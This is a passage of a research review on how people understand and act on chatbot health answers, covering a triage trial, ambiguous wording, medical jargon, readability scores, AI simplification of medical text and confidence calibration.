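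Readers may also not know whether a link leads to a clinical trial, a patient leaflet or an advertisement. A label giving the type and date of the evidence, such as "review of 12 trials, 2024", would tell them before they click. But people have to notice the label and understand it. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, an experiment on nutrition with 828 people, participants frequently overlooked information about who had written a text, and it rarely changed their ratings when they did notice. Those labels named the author rather than the kind of evidence, so the result only suggests that evidence labels might also go unnoticed or have little effect.

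Publication dates are easy to understand but also easy to misuse. One participant in the study by Mayerhofer and colleagues dismissed a 2017 article as too old. That might be sensible for a new drug, but if researchers settled a question about treatment years ago, it could lead someone to reject a careful review and accept a blog post from last month.

A chatbot can also limit its searches to a library of vetted medical sources, so that the reader doesn't have to judge each website. This should keep out promotional articles and invented diseases, but the model could still add its own claims or misreport a good page. In the experiment with Theta, the links were already relevant and generally accurate, and people still accepted most of the wrong answers. A "trusted medical sources" badge might even increase trust in the parts of an answer that did not come from those sources. A small library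 may also have nothing on an unusual combination of symptoms, and the chatbot would then need to say so.

Some of CNTI's interviewees tried to get the same protection by telling a chatbot to use only "verified" or "evidence-based" references. This gives much weaker protection, because the user still relies on the model to select verified sources and has to assume that its answer matches them.

Some participants in the think-aloud study could not follow a research paper. Plain-language pages written for patients could help more readers check whether a source contains the claim, but people may not open even an easier source. In the coffee study, every answer came with a popular article and a journal page, and most participants opened neither. Simplified pages can also leave out the exceptions that matter most to a particular patient, such as a warning that applies only to people with kidney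 disease. Showing the plain-language passage in the answer, with a link to the full evidence, would make the text easier to understand and let people read it without leaving the chat. Researchers could test this design by measuring whether readers reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

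## What makes a health answer ambiguous, and what does ambiguity do to decisions?

A health answer is ambiguous if a careful reader could understand it in more than one way and would act differently depending on the interpretation. A person with a bad headache who reads "this may be migraine" might take a painkiller and lie down, or might treat "may" as a reason to see a doctor. Even when every linked page supports the claim beside it, an ambiguous answer can leave the reader unsure what to do.

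### Five kinds of ambiguity

| Kind | Sample answer | What the reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Vague probability word | "This may be migraine." | Whether "may" means 5% or 80% |
| Unranked list of causes | "Possible causes include migraine, sinusitis, dehydration and a brain haemorrhage." | Which cause is most likely, and which to rule out first |
| Good and bad advice together | "Take ibuprofen with food, drink plenty of water and tell your pharmacist you are on lisinopril." | Which piece of advice could do harm |
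| A condition the reader cannot judge | "Go to hospital if the headache is unusually severe." | Whether their own headache counts |
| An answer that depends on the wording of the question | "Rest in a dark, quiet room." | Whether a slightly different question would have produced "call an ambulance" |

A list of causes could start with the most likely, start with the most dangerous, or have no order. A reader who assumes the most likely cause comes first will worry about migraine, and one who looks for the worst cause will worry about a haemorrhage.

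Conditional advice tells the reader when to act, but it only helps if the reader can tell whether the condition is met. "Go to hospital if the headache is unusually severe" doesn't help someone who has never had a migraine decide, because they have nothing to compare the headache with. "Go to hospital if the pain reached its worst within minutes" is easier to apply because the reader can remember whether that happened. Medical terms the reader doesn't know can also make conditional advice hard to apply.

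Readers are unlikely to notice that an answer depends on how they worded the question, because most people ask only once. Advice such as "rest in a dark, quiet room" is clear on its own, and the problem appears only when someone compares it with the answer to a differently worded version of the question.

### Words for probability

European medicine leaflets give frequency words fixed meanings. A "very common" side effect occurs in at least 10% of users, a "common" one in 1% to under 10%, an "uncommon" one in 0.1% to under 1%, and a "rare" one in 0.01% to under 0.1%. "Common" has no such limit in everyday speech, so someone who has never seen the definition could easily take it to mean a third or a half of users, and might then refuse a useful tablet because of a side effect that 2% of people get.

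Medicine leaflets reduce the risk of misreading a word like "common" by printing a number beside it, as in "common (may affect up to 1 in 10 people)". The number rules out a guess of one in three, but it still leaves a wide range, because "common" covers side effects that affect one person in 100 as well as those that affect nine in 100.

Chatbots have no agreed scale for words like "common" and "may", and their training text uses these words for very different levels of risk. Suppose 70 of every 100 people with a certain kind of headache have migraine and one has a bleed. "It may be migraine" and "it may be a bleed" are then both true, although migraine is 70 times as likely.

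### Medical odds or the system's own doubt?

"It may be migraine" can also express two kinds of uncertainty. It may refer to how often people with these symptoms turn out to have migraine, or to the chance that the model is wrong about the medical facts.

The medical odds in an answer don't show how reliable the answer is. A textbook might establish beyond reasonable dispute that 70% of people with certain symptoms have migraine. If a model reports this figure correctly, there is little reason to doubt its answer, although any one patient still has a 30% chance of having something else. A model could also state, without giving any odds, that a medicine never causes headaches. If its training text contained almost nothing about that medicine, there would be good reason to doubt the answer.

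A reader who sees only "may" cannot tell whether the medical outcome is uncertain or the model might be wrong, and the two call for different responses. If the medical odds are 70%, the patient needs an examination or a test, and looking up another website won't help much. If the model may be wrong, a pharmacist or a reliable website could settle the matter quickly.

A percentage can still be ambiguous. "70% likely to be migraine" could describe how common migraine is among people with these symptoms or how sure the model is of its answer. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) points out that the confidence a model states depends on how the prompt asks for it and does not come from the model inspecting its own knowledge. A clearer answer would use separate sentences: "About 70 in 100 people with these symptoms have migraine.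 You have not said how quickly the pain started, and that could change my advice."

### The Nature Medicine trial

The best evidence on how people use chatbot answers to make medical decisions comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults what they would do in everyday medical scenarios.

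Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, on conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each one until they agreed which of five levels of care was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The scenarios included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

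The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. All participants chose a level of care and named the conditions that led them to choose it. The researchers counted the conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. They also tested the models without a human user, giving them the full scenarios and asking the same two questions.

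| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final response | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

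The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among participants with a chatbot. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* puts the control group's success rate at more than 40%. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. Across all four groups, 43.0% of these responses were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

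On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but only 69% of the time in conversation, so gaps in their knowledge were not the main obstacle to naming the condition. About 26 percentage points were lost between the participant's reading of the scenario and the model's suggestions, and at least 34 more between those suggestions and the participant's final response. The models were less accurate about the level of care, even with the full scenario. Even GPT-4o was wrong about a third of the time.

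Participants were somewhat more confident when they had judged the urgency correctly. The GPT-4o group was more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, even though using one had not improved their own decisions. They never learned their scores, and a fluent conversation may have seemed more helpful than it was.

### What users left out and what they misread

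To find out where the conversations failed, Bean and colleagues read 30 of them, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to the model's questions. In a conversation about gallstones, the user never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that could have pointed to the cause.

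These participants had the full scenario on screen, while a person with real symptoms has to notice and remember the details. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations in the HealthChat-11K collection, also found that users may unintentionally leave out context, and that the answers can mislead them as a result. Some participants in the trial also narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" A model can answer that question correctly without mentioning a more likely cause.

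The models misinterpreted some messages too. In two of the 30 conversations, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the problem, "pre-eclampsia" in one case and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In two more, the model's first suggestions were right, but it added wrong ones after the user gave more details. One reply recommended calling a partial US phone number and also "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number. Users sometimes recovered from such mistakes. In a scenario about kidney stones, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the user guided it back to a correct conclusion.

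Choosing among the models' suggestions was harder. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final responses, and 38.7% of these were on the list. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants' own judgement added very little.

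The trial comes close to testing how people handle a list of causes, but it did not vary the lists, so it cannot show how many more participants would have chosen well if the models had ranked the causes or explained how they differed. Some participants may also have understood the list but disagreed with it.

The Oxford Internet Institute, where Bean works, said that the models often mixed good and bad information and that users struggled to tell them apart. *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, a small study from March 2026, found a similar problem with answers to patients' questions. Five physicians saw clear differences in quality between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and scored ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand.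 With so few raters, the size of these differences is uncertain, but ease of reading was not a reliable guide to quality.

### The same symptoms in different words

Two participants in the trial described the haemorrhage scenario to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to Science News, one wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to seek immediate medical attention. The other called it a "terrible headache". GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and recommended resting in a dark, quiet room, advice that could be fatal for someone with a haemorrhage.

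Bean and colleagues describe the two messages as very similar and treat the result as an extreme case of inconsistency. This is only partly fair, because a sudden start is one of the main signs of this kind of bleed, and a doctor would also be more alarmed by the first message. But a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light needs urgent attention anyway, so the second answer was wrong even though the message lacked the word "suddenly", and the user had no way of knowing that the word mattered so much.

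Some newer models can also change their advice in response to details that should make little difference. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models on 16 versions each of an asthma emergency and a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The versions differed in the patient's race and gender, barriers to care, and whether they included a remark that might sway the judgement. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only seven of the 16 asthma versions and nine of the 16 diabetes versions. These prompts used a rigid exam format, and Claude did much better on asthma in another test, so the rates probably don't apply to ordinary conversations.

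Asking the same question twice is a weaker test than rewording it, because a model that answers identical questions consistently can still change its answer when the wording changes. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, GPT-5.5 was the most consistent of three models on repeated questions and also gave the most acceptable answers. All three sometimes recommended too little care, mainly in acute and high-risk cases, and repeating a wrong answer consistently doesn't help a patient.

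### Do newer models do better?

The models in the Nature Medicine trial date from 2024, and current ones know more medicine and follow long conversations better. Newer studies of triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) give mixed results. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, a 2025 preprint, tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times per case. The best model, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time, and newer models did no better overall than older ones.

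In January 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, on 30 scenarios, each written with and without findings such as laboratory values. The product recommended too little care in 51.6% of emergencies (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*).

Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that the format of the test caused much of this. The prompts required the model to choose A, B, C or D, use only the information in the message, and ask no clarifying questions. The researchers could not get access to ChatGPT Health, so they tested five other models on 17 scenarios of their own, first in the exam format and then as messages a patient might type. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1%.

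The multiple-choice format had a much larger effect on a single asthma case, which the researchers ran 25 times per model in each format:

| Model | Right with a forced A–D choice | Right in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

This is good evidence that an exam format can make a model look more dangerous than it is, but weaker evidence that patients would get the right message, because two language models picked out the main recommendation in each reply to the patient-style messages. A worried person skimming the same reply might pick out something else, as many participants did in the Nature Medicine trial. Even by the more favorable measure, three replies in ten recommended the wrong level of care.

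None of these newer studies had people use the chatbot to reach a decision, so they cannot show whether the gap between models alone and models with users has closed. Exam scores can't show this either. Bean and colleagues compared their results with the same models' scores on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right response.

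Simulated patients are cheaper than recruited participants, but they were a poor substitute. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with GPT-4o, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the human rates. They also did poorly on different scenarios from the ones people found hard to diagnose. A newer model that does well with simulated patients may therefore still do badly with real ones.

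### Clarifying questions

A doctor who hears "I have a terrible headache" will ask when it started. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) lists three acceptable responses when a chatbot lacks an important fact: asking for it, saying that it is missing, and expressing suitable uncertainty. Asking can remove the ambiguity, while the other two responses only report it.

*Hx2Dx* (2026), a test of diagnosis through conversation, shows how much the questions matter for recent models. The researchers gave other models the conversations of the best interviewer, GLM 5.3 Flash, and had them make a diagnosis without asking anything further. Accuracy rose from 38.5% to 52.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, from 47.4% to 56.3% for GPT Luna 6 and from 50.3% to 54.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

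The paper concludes that models do worse in conversation mainly because they fail to gather the evidence. The figures for GPT Luna 6 make this less certain. It was right 83.9% of the time when it received the case without a conversation, so better questions recovered only about 9 of the 36 points it had lost. Perhaps even the best interviewer missed decisive facts, or perhaps models use facts less well when they are scattered through a conversation. *CLIMB* (2026), another test of diagnosis in conversation, cites earlier work that supports the second explanation. In that work, models that reason at length before answering lost as much accuracy over several turns as other models, and their longer replies introduced more unwarranted assumptions.

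In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Google researchers Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran four studies in which 163 people asked about their own health. In the first, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for several turns before answering over one that answered at once. One participant said the exchange with questions felt like a real conversation, and that working out how much information to give was normally a problem.

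In the second study, only one of ten participants directly answered the chatbot's questions. The chatbot now gave long answers, with questions at the end or in the middle. People skimmed the answers and missed the questions or thought they were optional. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". The researchers then moved the answer into a separate column, so the main conversation contained only the questions.

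In the last study, 130 people used this design and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order.

| | Question-asking chatbot | Ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| First reply contained a specific clarifying question | 87.7% | 8.0% |
| Average length, questions about the cause of symptoms | 4.96 turns | 3.29 turns |
| Average length, other health questions | 3.43 turns | 4.44 turns |

Participants found the question-asking chatbot more helpful and better tailored to their situation. But when they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, or which they would choose next time. Sayres and colleagues changed the layout and the questions together, so their study cannot separate the two effects. More importantly, they measured satisfaction, not whether the answers were right or led to better decisions. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer might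 earn more trust if it asks sensible questions first.

A little evidence comes from real patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for a preset safety reason, though they corrected or added to as many as six of them. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. The study suggests that patients can complete a medical interview with a chatbot under a physician's supervision, which people at home don't have.

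Asking too many questions has drawbacks. Conversations about symptoms were 50% longer with the question-asking chatbot, and people who turn to chatbots for speed may give up before they get an answer. In the second study by Sayres and colleagues, those who preferred the ordinary chatbot mostly felt that their needs did not require narrowing down. Someone who wants to know what a vaccine protects against, for example, has no symptoms to describe. Simply telling a model to ask more questions may not help, since Sayres and colleagues cite earlier research in which that instruction made performance worse.

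In an emergency, delaying advice to ask questions can do harm. Someone with a sudden, severe headache should not have to answer ten questions before reading that they need an ambulance. A chatbot could give the urgent advice first, with a condition that the reader can judge: "If the pain reached its worst within minutes, call an ambulance now. If it built up slowly, tell me whether your neck is stiff." After that, a question is worth the reader's time only if the answer could change the advice. For example, learning that the headache started suddenly could change the advice from resting to calling an ambulance.

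## How do medical terms and difficult text affect understanding?

The advice "Call an ambulance if you develop dyspnoea" only helps people who know that dyspnoea means shortness of breath. Someone who has never seen the word will at least notice and can look it up. A familiar word with a special medical meaning is easier to misread, because the reader has no reason to look it up. For example, patients may not realise that an "unremarkable" scan is good news and that an "impressive" one is usually bad news.

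### Unknown terms and familiar words

*Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases* (Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues, 2022) tested both kinds of jargon on 215 adults without medical training at the Minnesota State Fair.

| Phrase | What the doctor means | Understood |
|---|---|---|
| "Have you been febrile?" | Have you had a fever? | 9% |
| "You will need to be NPO" | You must not eat or drink | 11% |
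| Cancer screening results are "negative" | The test found no cancer | 96% |
| Chest X-ray was "unremarkable" | Good news | 80% |
| Tumour is "progressing" | Bad news | 79% |
| "Your nodes are positive" | The cancer has spread | 67% |
| Neuro exam is "grossly intact" | Good news | 41% |
| X-ray findings were "quite impressive" | Usually bad news | 21% |
| "Occult infection" | A hidden infection | 2% |

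Few people knew the technical term or the abbreviation, while the share who understood familiar words ranged from 96% to 2%, depending on the word. Gotlieb and colleagues suggest that people learned what "negative" means from COVID-19 testing. More people associated "occult infection" with a curse than with a hidden infection.

The format of the questions affects these comparisons. People explained "febrile", "NPO" and "occult infection" in their own words, but for the X-ray phrases they only had to choose between good news, bad news and unsure. Random choices would be right a third of the time, but only 21% of people were right about "impressive", so the word seems to have misled them.

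Plainer wording helped. "Nothing by mouth" raised understanding from 11% to 75%, but Gotlieb and colleagues recommend simply telling patients not to eat or drink. When told they did "not have an infection" in their blood, 97% of people understood, compared with 87% when told their blood culture was "negative".

People may misunderstand a term without realising it. *Effect of a Clear Communication Training on Medical Residents' Use of Jargon* cites research in which patients misunderstood words such as "fracture" and "benign" even when they said they knew them. An unknown term can at least make readers cautious, as when older adults in the think-aloud study lost confidence in the chatbot's replies.

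### The Flesch Reading Ease formula

Many studies of chatbot answers use a formula to estimate how hard the text is, without testing any readers. One of the most common is the Flesch Reading Ease score:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. Two cases show how it works:

| Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Calculation | Score |
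|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | 206.835 − 20.3 − 152.28 | about 34 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 206.835 − 12.18 − 118.44 | about 76 |

*Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* uses a scale on which the text scoring 34 is "difficult" and the text scoring 76 is "fairly easy", or about right for a 12-year-old. The easier text's shorter words account for 34 of the 42 points between them, and its shorter sentences account for the other eight.

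The readability formula counts syllables and doesn't measure whether readers know the words. "Your test was negative" has four words and six syllables, so it scores about 76. "Your test was positive" gets the same score, although it means the opposite. "Have you been febrile?" scores 97, or "very easy", yet only 9% of people at the fair understood it.

Even a reader who knows every word may not know what a result means for them. One person interviewed for *Patient Recommendations for the Content and Design of Electronic Returns*, a study of genetic test results, asked, "Is negative good or bad?" A reader who knows that "negative" means the test found nothing may still wonder whether it could have missed something or whether they need another test. A longer answer could explain this, but it would probably get a worse readability score.

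### How hard are chatbot answers to read?

US health organisations commonly recommend that patient materials be no harder than sixth-grade level (ages 11 to 12), which corresponds to a Flesch score of at least 80. By default, recent chatbots give answers that are much harder to read than this. *Mapping the Reliability-Readability Gap in the Education of Patients* tested six models on macular degeneration, an eye disease. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* covered bowel disease, and *Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia* covered anaesthesia for children.

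| Topic | Lowest model score | Highest model score |
|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 22.6 (Qwen3-Max) | 48.2 (DeepSeek-v3.2) |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 15.0 (Qwen3-Max) | 36.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Anaesthesia for children | 36.5 (Perplexity) | 52.1 (ChatGPT) |

The scores depend partly on the topic. ChatGPT averaged 52.1 on anaesthesia but 27.5 on macular degeneration, although the versions tested may have differed. "Macular degeneration" has eight syllables in two words, so every mention lowers the score, even if the patient reading it has known the term for years.

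### Asking for simpler wording

Users can ask for easier text, and chatbots usually provide it. *Comparing the Readability and Content Quality of Online Patient Education Materials*, a study of breast surgery information, found that ChatGPT's median Flesch score rose from 42.9 to 74.3 when the researchers asked for a simplified version. But *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of 31 studies, found that models do not reliably reach the sixth-grade reading target.

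The user's instructions make a large difference to how hard an answer is to read. Basharat, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT and low back pain*, put 25 questions to GPT-4.5 with six different instructions. When they asked for language suited to a patient's understanding, the answers were at university level, with a median grade of 13.2. Asking for sixth-grade text produced an average grade of 8.3. Asking for fourth-grade text lowered the median to 5.8, but doctors rated those answers 0.29 points less accurate, on a three-point scale, than answers given without special instructions. Across all the instructions, most shortcomings were omissions, such as missing safety advice, and fewer than 6% of answers were completely wrong.

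This may exaggerate the drawbacks of plain language. The fourth-grade prompt began "I am a 4th grader", and ChatGPT replied that the user might have "played too hard". ChatGPT may have left out advice because it was answering a child. An adult would do better to ask for short sentences and everyday words. The analysis also treated three doctors' ratings of the same answer as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

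Chatbots could also adjust the reading level themselves. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) took 400 questions about eyes from YouTube comments and tested whether four models answered at the same reading level as the question. Without instructions, the models scored only 0.16 to 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When software calculated each question's level and gave it to the model, agreement rose to between 0.69 and 0.94. The three leading models remained at least 95% accurate, though answers from GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 became slightly less complete.

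However, the readability of a question is a poor measure of what its writer can read. A 100-word comment with no full stop and 1.3 syllables per word scores about −5, so this method would produce a university-level answer. Someone who struggles with punctuation could get a harder answer than someone who punctuates well. In the study, 26 of the 400 questions scored below zero, probably because of missing full stops.

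### Personalised summaries

In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether 50 US adults with no medical training understood summaries of medical research. Each person read three expert-written summaries and answered questions about them. For three other pieces of research, they first asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then produced a summary tailored to what they had asked.

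Average comprehension scores rose from 9.03 with the expert summaries to 9.83 with the personalised ones, a gain of 0.80 points (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50 participants, 27 scored higher, 13 scored lower and ten scored the same. Most who scored lower lost one point, but in some of the larger drops the chatbot had added speculation or moved away from the main findings.

Factors other than personalisation may explain the gain. Participants always read the expert summaries first, so they had more practice when they reached the personalised ones. They also discussed the research with a chatbot before reading its summary, which could have helped them regardless of what the summary contained. Another 33 people completed the first stage but did not finish the study, and those who stayed may have been more interested or found the task easier.

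Participants rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine qualities in the questionnaire, including simplicity and faithfulness to the research. But these ratings had almost no correlation with how well they understood the summaries.

Chan and colleagues also tested how personalisation affects accuracy, using participants' survey profiles instead of their conversations. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

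| Information about the reader | Simplified claims that the research supported | Added explanations that other medical papers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 64.2% |
| A list of facts | 95.2% | 50.9% |
| The same facts as a first-person story | 92.3% | 48.8% |

For the last column, software checked the explanations against only five short passages from medical papers, which could easily miss evidence for a true statement. The column therefore does not show that half the explanations were false. But the drop suggests that tailoring leads the model to add more claims that are hard to verify. Some models also reinforced biases about protected groups, though GPT-5.2 never did in this test. The highest rate was 6.5% of summaries, for a small Qwen model given the story version.

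### Simplified medical text

The largest experiment, from Google, is *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). It randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, versions simplified by Google's Gemini, or both. Across six subjects, simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%. The gain was 14.6 percentage points on biomedical papers, which 783 participants read.

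Two studies tested hospital discharge letters, which tell patients about their treatment and what to do at home. In *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension*, Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) gave 48 trained patient actors an original letter and a GPT-4 version, in random order. The actors fully reported 45.7% of the key points after reading the GPT-4 version, compared with 38.5% after the original. For medication, the figures were 66.9% and 50.8%.

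*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect in Italy. Among 341 adults recruited online, the median score was 4 out of 5 with a GPT-4 letter and 2 with the original. Among 791 medical and nursing students, who read a longer letter, the medians were 4 and 3 out of 6. The researchers assigned the letters by whether a person's age was odd or even, which is not true randomisation but probably produced similar groups. Each experiment used a single invented letter, so the results may depend on how badly written the original was.

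*Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, a randomised trial with 803 people, also found that simplified text improved understanding without meaningfully changing anxiety.

None of these studies compared the AI's version with a plain-language version written by a person. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, in which 150 people recruited online read summaries of 50 research papers. Participants rated the AI-written and human-written summaries about equally, but answered more questions correctly after reading the human-written ones.

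Readability formulas would have predicted the wrong result in two of these studies. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the AI summaries scored as easier to read than the human ones, but people understood them less well. In the Italian study of the general public, the GPT-4 letter scored 48.6 on an Italian readability index and the original scored 49.9, where higher is easier. Yet the median comprehension score was twice as high with the GPT-4 letter, which had a clearer structure and explained more. The index does not measure either of these.

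### What simplification can cost

Removing exceptions makes a text easier to read. "Take one tablet twice a day, unless your kidney function is reduced" has a Flesch reading-ease score of about 75. Without the exception, the sentence scores 102 but is dangerous for someone with kidney disease.

GPT-4 made omissions of this kind in the discharge letters, dropping five of the 72 safety points in the originals. Holderried and colleagues excluded those five from the comparison, although a patient who received only the GPT-4 letter could not have learnt them. If readers of the original would have reported them as often as the other points, including them would reduce the GPT-4 letters' advantage from about seven percentage points to four. Even with those points excluded, the actors missed 24.3% of the key information in the simplified letters.

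Simplification can also introduce errors, because each added explanation is a new claim. *FactPICO* (2024) found that, among older models, those that simplified descriptions of medical trials more also added more false information. But explanations can also make a text understandable. The largest gain in the Google study, 38 percentage points, was on a question about a lung disease. The simplified passage was longer than the original because it explained emphysema as damage to the air sacs and fibrosis as scarring.

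Text can be easier to read without being less complete. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* compared 90 answers about back surgery. Gemini's answers were the easiest to read and the least complete on average, but readability and completeness were almost unrelated across individual answers. The difference may therefore come from how the models write, rather than from plain language having to leave things out.

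Simplification may also increase people's confidence more than their understanding. In the Google study, readers of simplified text were more confident and found the questions easier, but still got more than half of them wrong. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* reports positive results from two randomised experiments, but these measured only whether people felt they understood, not their actual understanding.

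Feeling well informed can be a poor guide to how much someone has understood. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, 334 people read a long, medium or short consent form for medical research and answered 14 questions. They got 65.7% right with the long form, 79.3% with the medium form and 69.3% with the short form, but between 93% and 96% of each group felt well informed. The medium form worked best, so cutting a text further can undo some of the benefit.

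### Who gains and who is left out

People with the least medical knowledge may gain the most from simpler text. In the Italian study of the general public, the GPT-4 letter raised scores by 1.67 points among people without a healthcare background and by 0.46 among those with one. People with more education and better health literacy still understood the simplified letter better than others.

Age seems to matter less, though the evidence is limited. At the Minnesota State Fair, older people understood "nothing by mouth" better than younger people did, but understood "impressive" less well. Bert and colleagues found no clear effect of age in either of their studies, and neither did Chan and colleagues. Both groups recruited members of the public online, so they probably missed many older people who rarely use the internet. They also recruited few people with low health literacy. In the study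 by Chan and colleagues, all 50 participants answered a question about health statistics correctly, and about four-fifths of those in the brain scan trial had a degree.

People who write in simple language may also receive less information. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on many wordings of 60 low-risk health questions. When the wording suggested low health literacy, the answers left out more key content and gave fewer concrete next steps. The difference was small, at about 0.1 points on five-point scales, and doctors found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. The study did not test whether the missing content would have changed a reader's decision. Instructing the models to keep the medical content while using plain words reduced the loss in four of the five.

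Writing in a second language may cause a similar problem. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) found that 34 models gave lower-quality responses to less fluent English, although it tested writing tasks, not health questions. Using a language other than English was not always a disadvantage, since four of the five models in the study by Xu and colleagues gave slightly fuller answers in Chinese than in English.

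Most research on simplification barely covers people reading in a second language. The Google study excluded anyone who did not use English as a primary language, and the usual readability formulas are designed mainly for English. The Italian study of the general public gives slight evidence that simplification could help these readers. People with another mother tongue understood the original letter less well than native speakers, but mother tongue did not significantly predict how well people understood the GPT-4 version. However, all participants were proficient in Italian, so the study does not cover people who can barely read the language of their discharge letter.

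## Can a chatbot tell how likely its answer is to be right?

A reader who understands the ibuprofen warning still can't tell from the text whether it is right. A confidence estimate beside the answer, such as "90% sure", could help, but only if it is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This estimate is about how likely the model is to be wrong, which is different from medical odds such as the share of headaches that turn out to be migraine.

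### Calibration and its limits

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, state this as a condition that should hold for every confidence level *p*:

P(the answer is right | confidence = *p*) = *p*

For example, of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers sort its answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

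ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions with two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model was overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, but ECE does not reflect the direction of the gaps.

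A low ECE does not make confidence useful. This model got 71 of the 100 answers right, so if it had stated 71% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have used that figure to pick out the 29 wrong answers. Constant confidence occurs in practice. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 100% confidence but was right only 80% of the time, and its confidence did not help identify the wrong answers.

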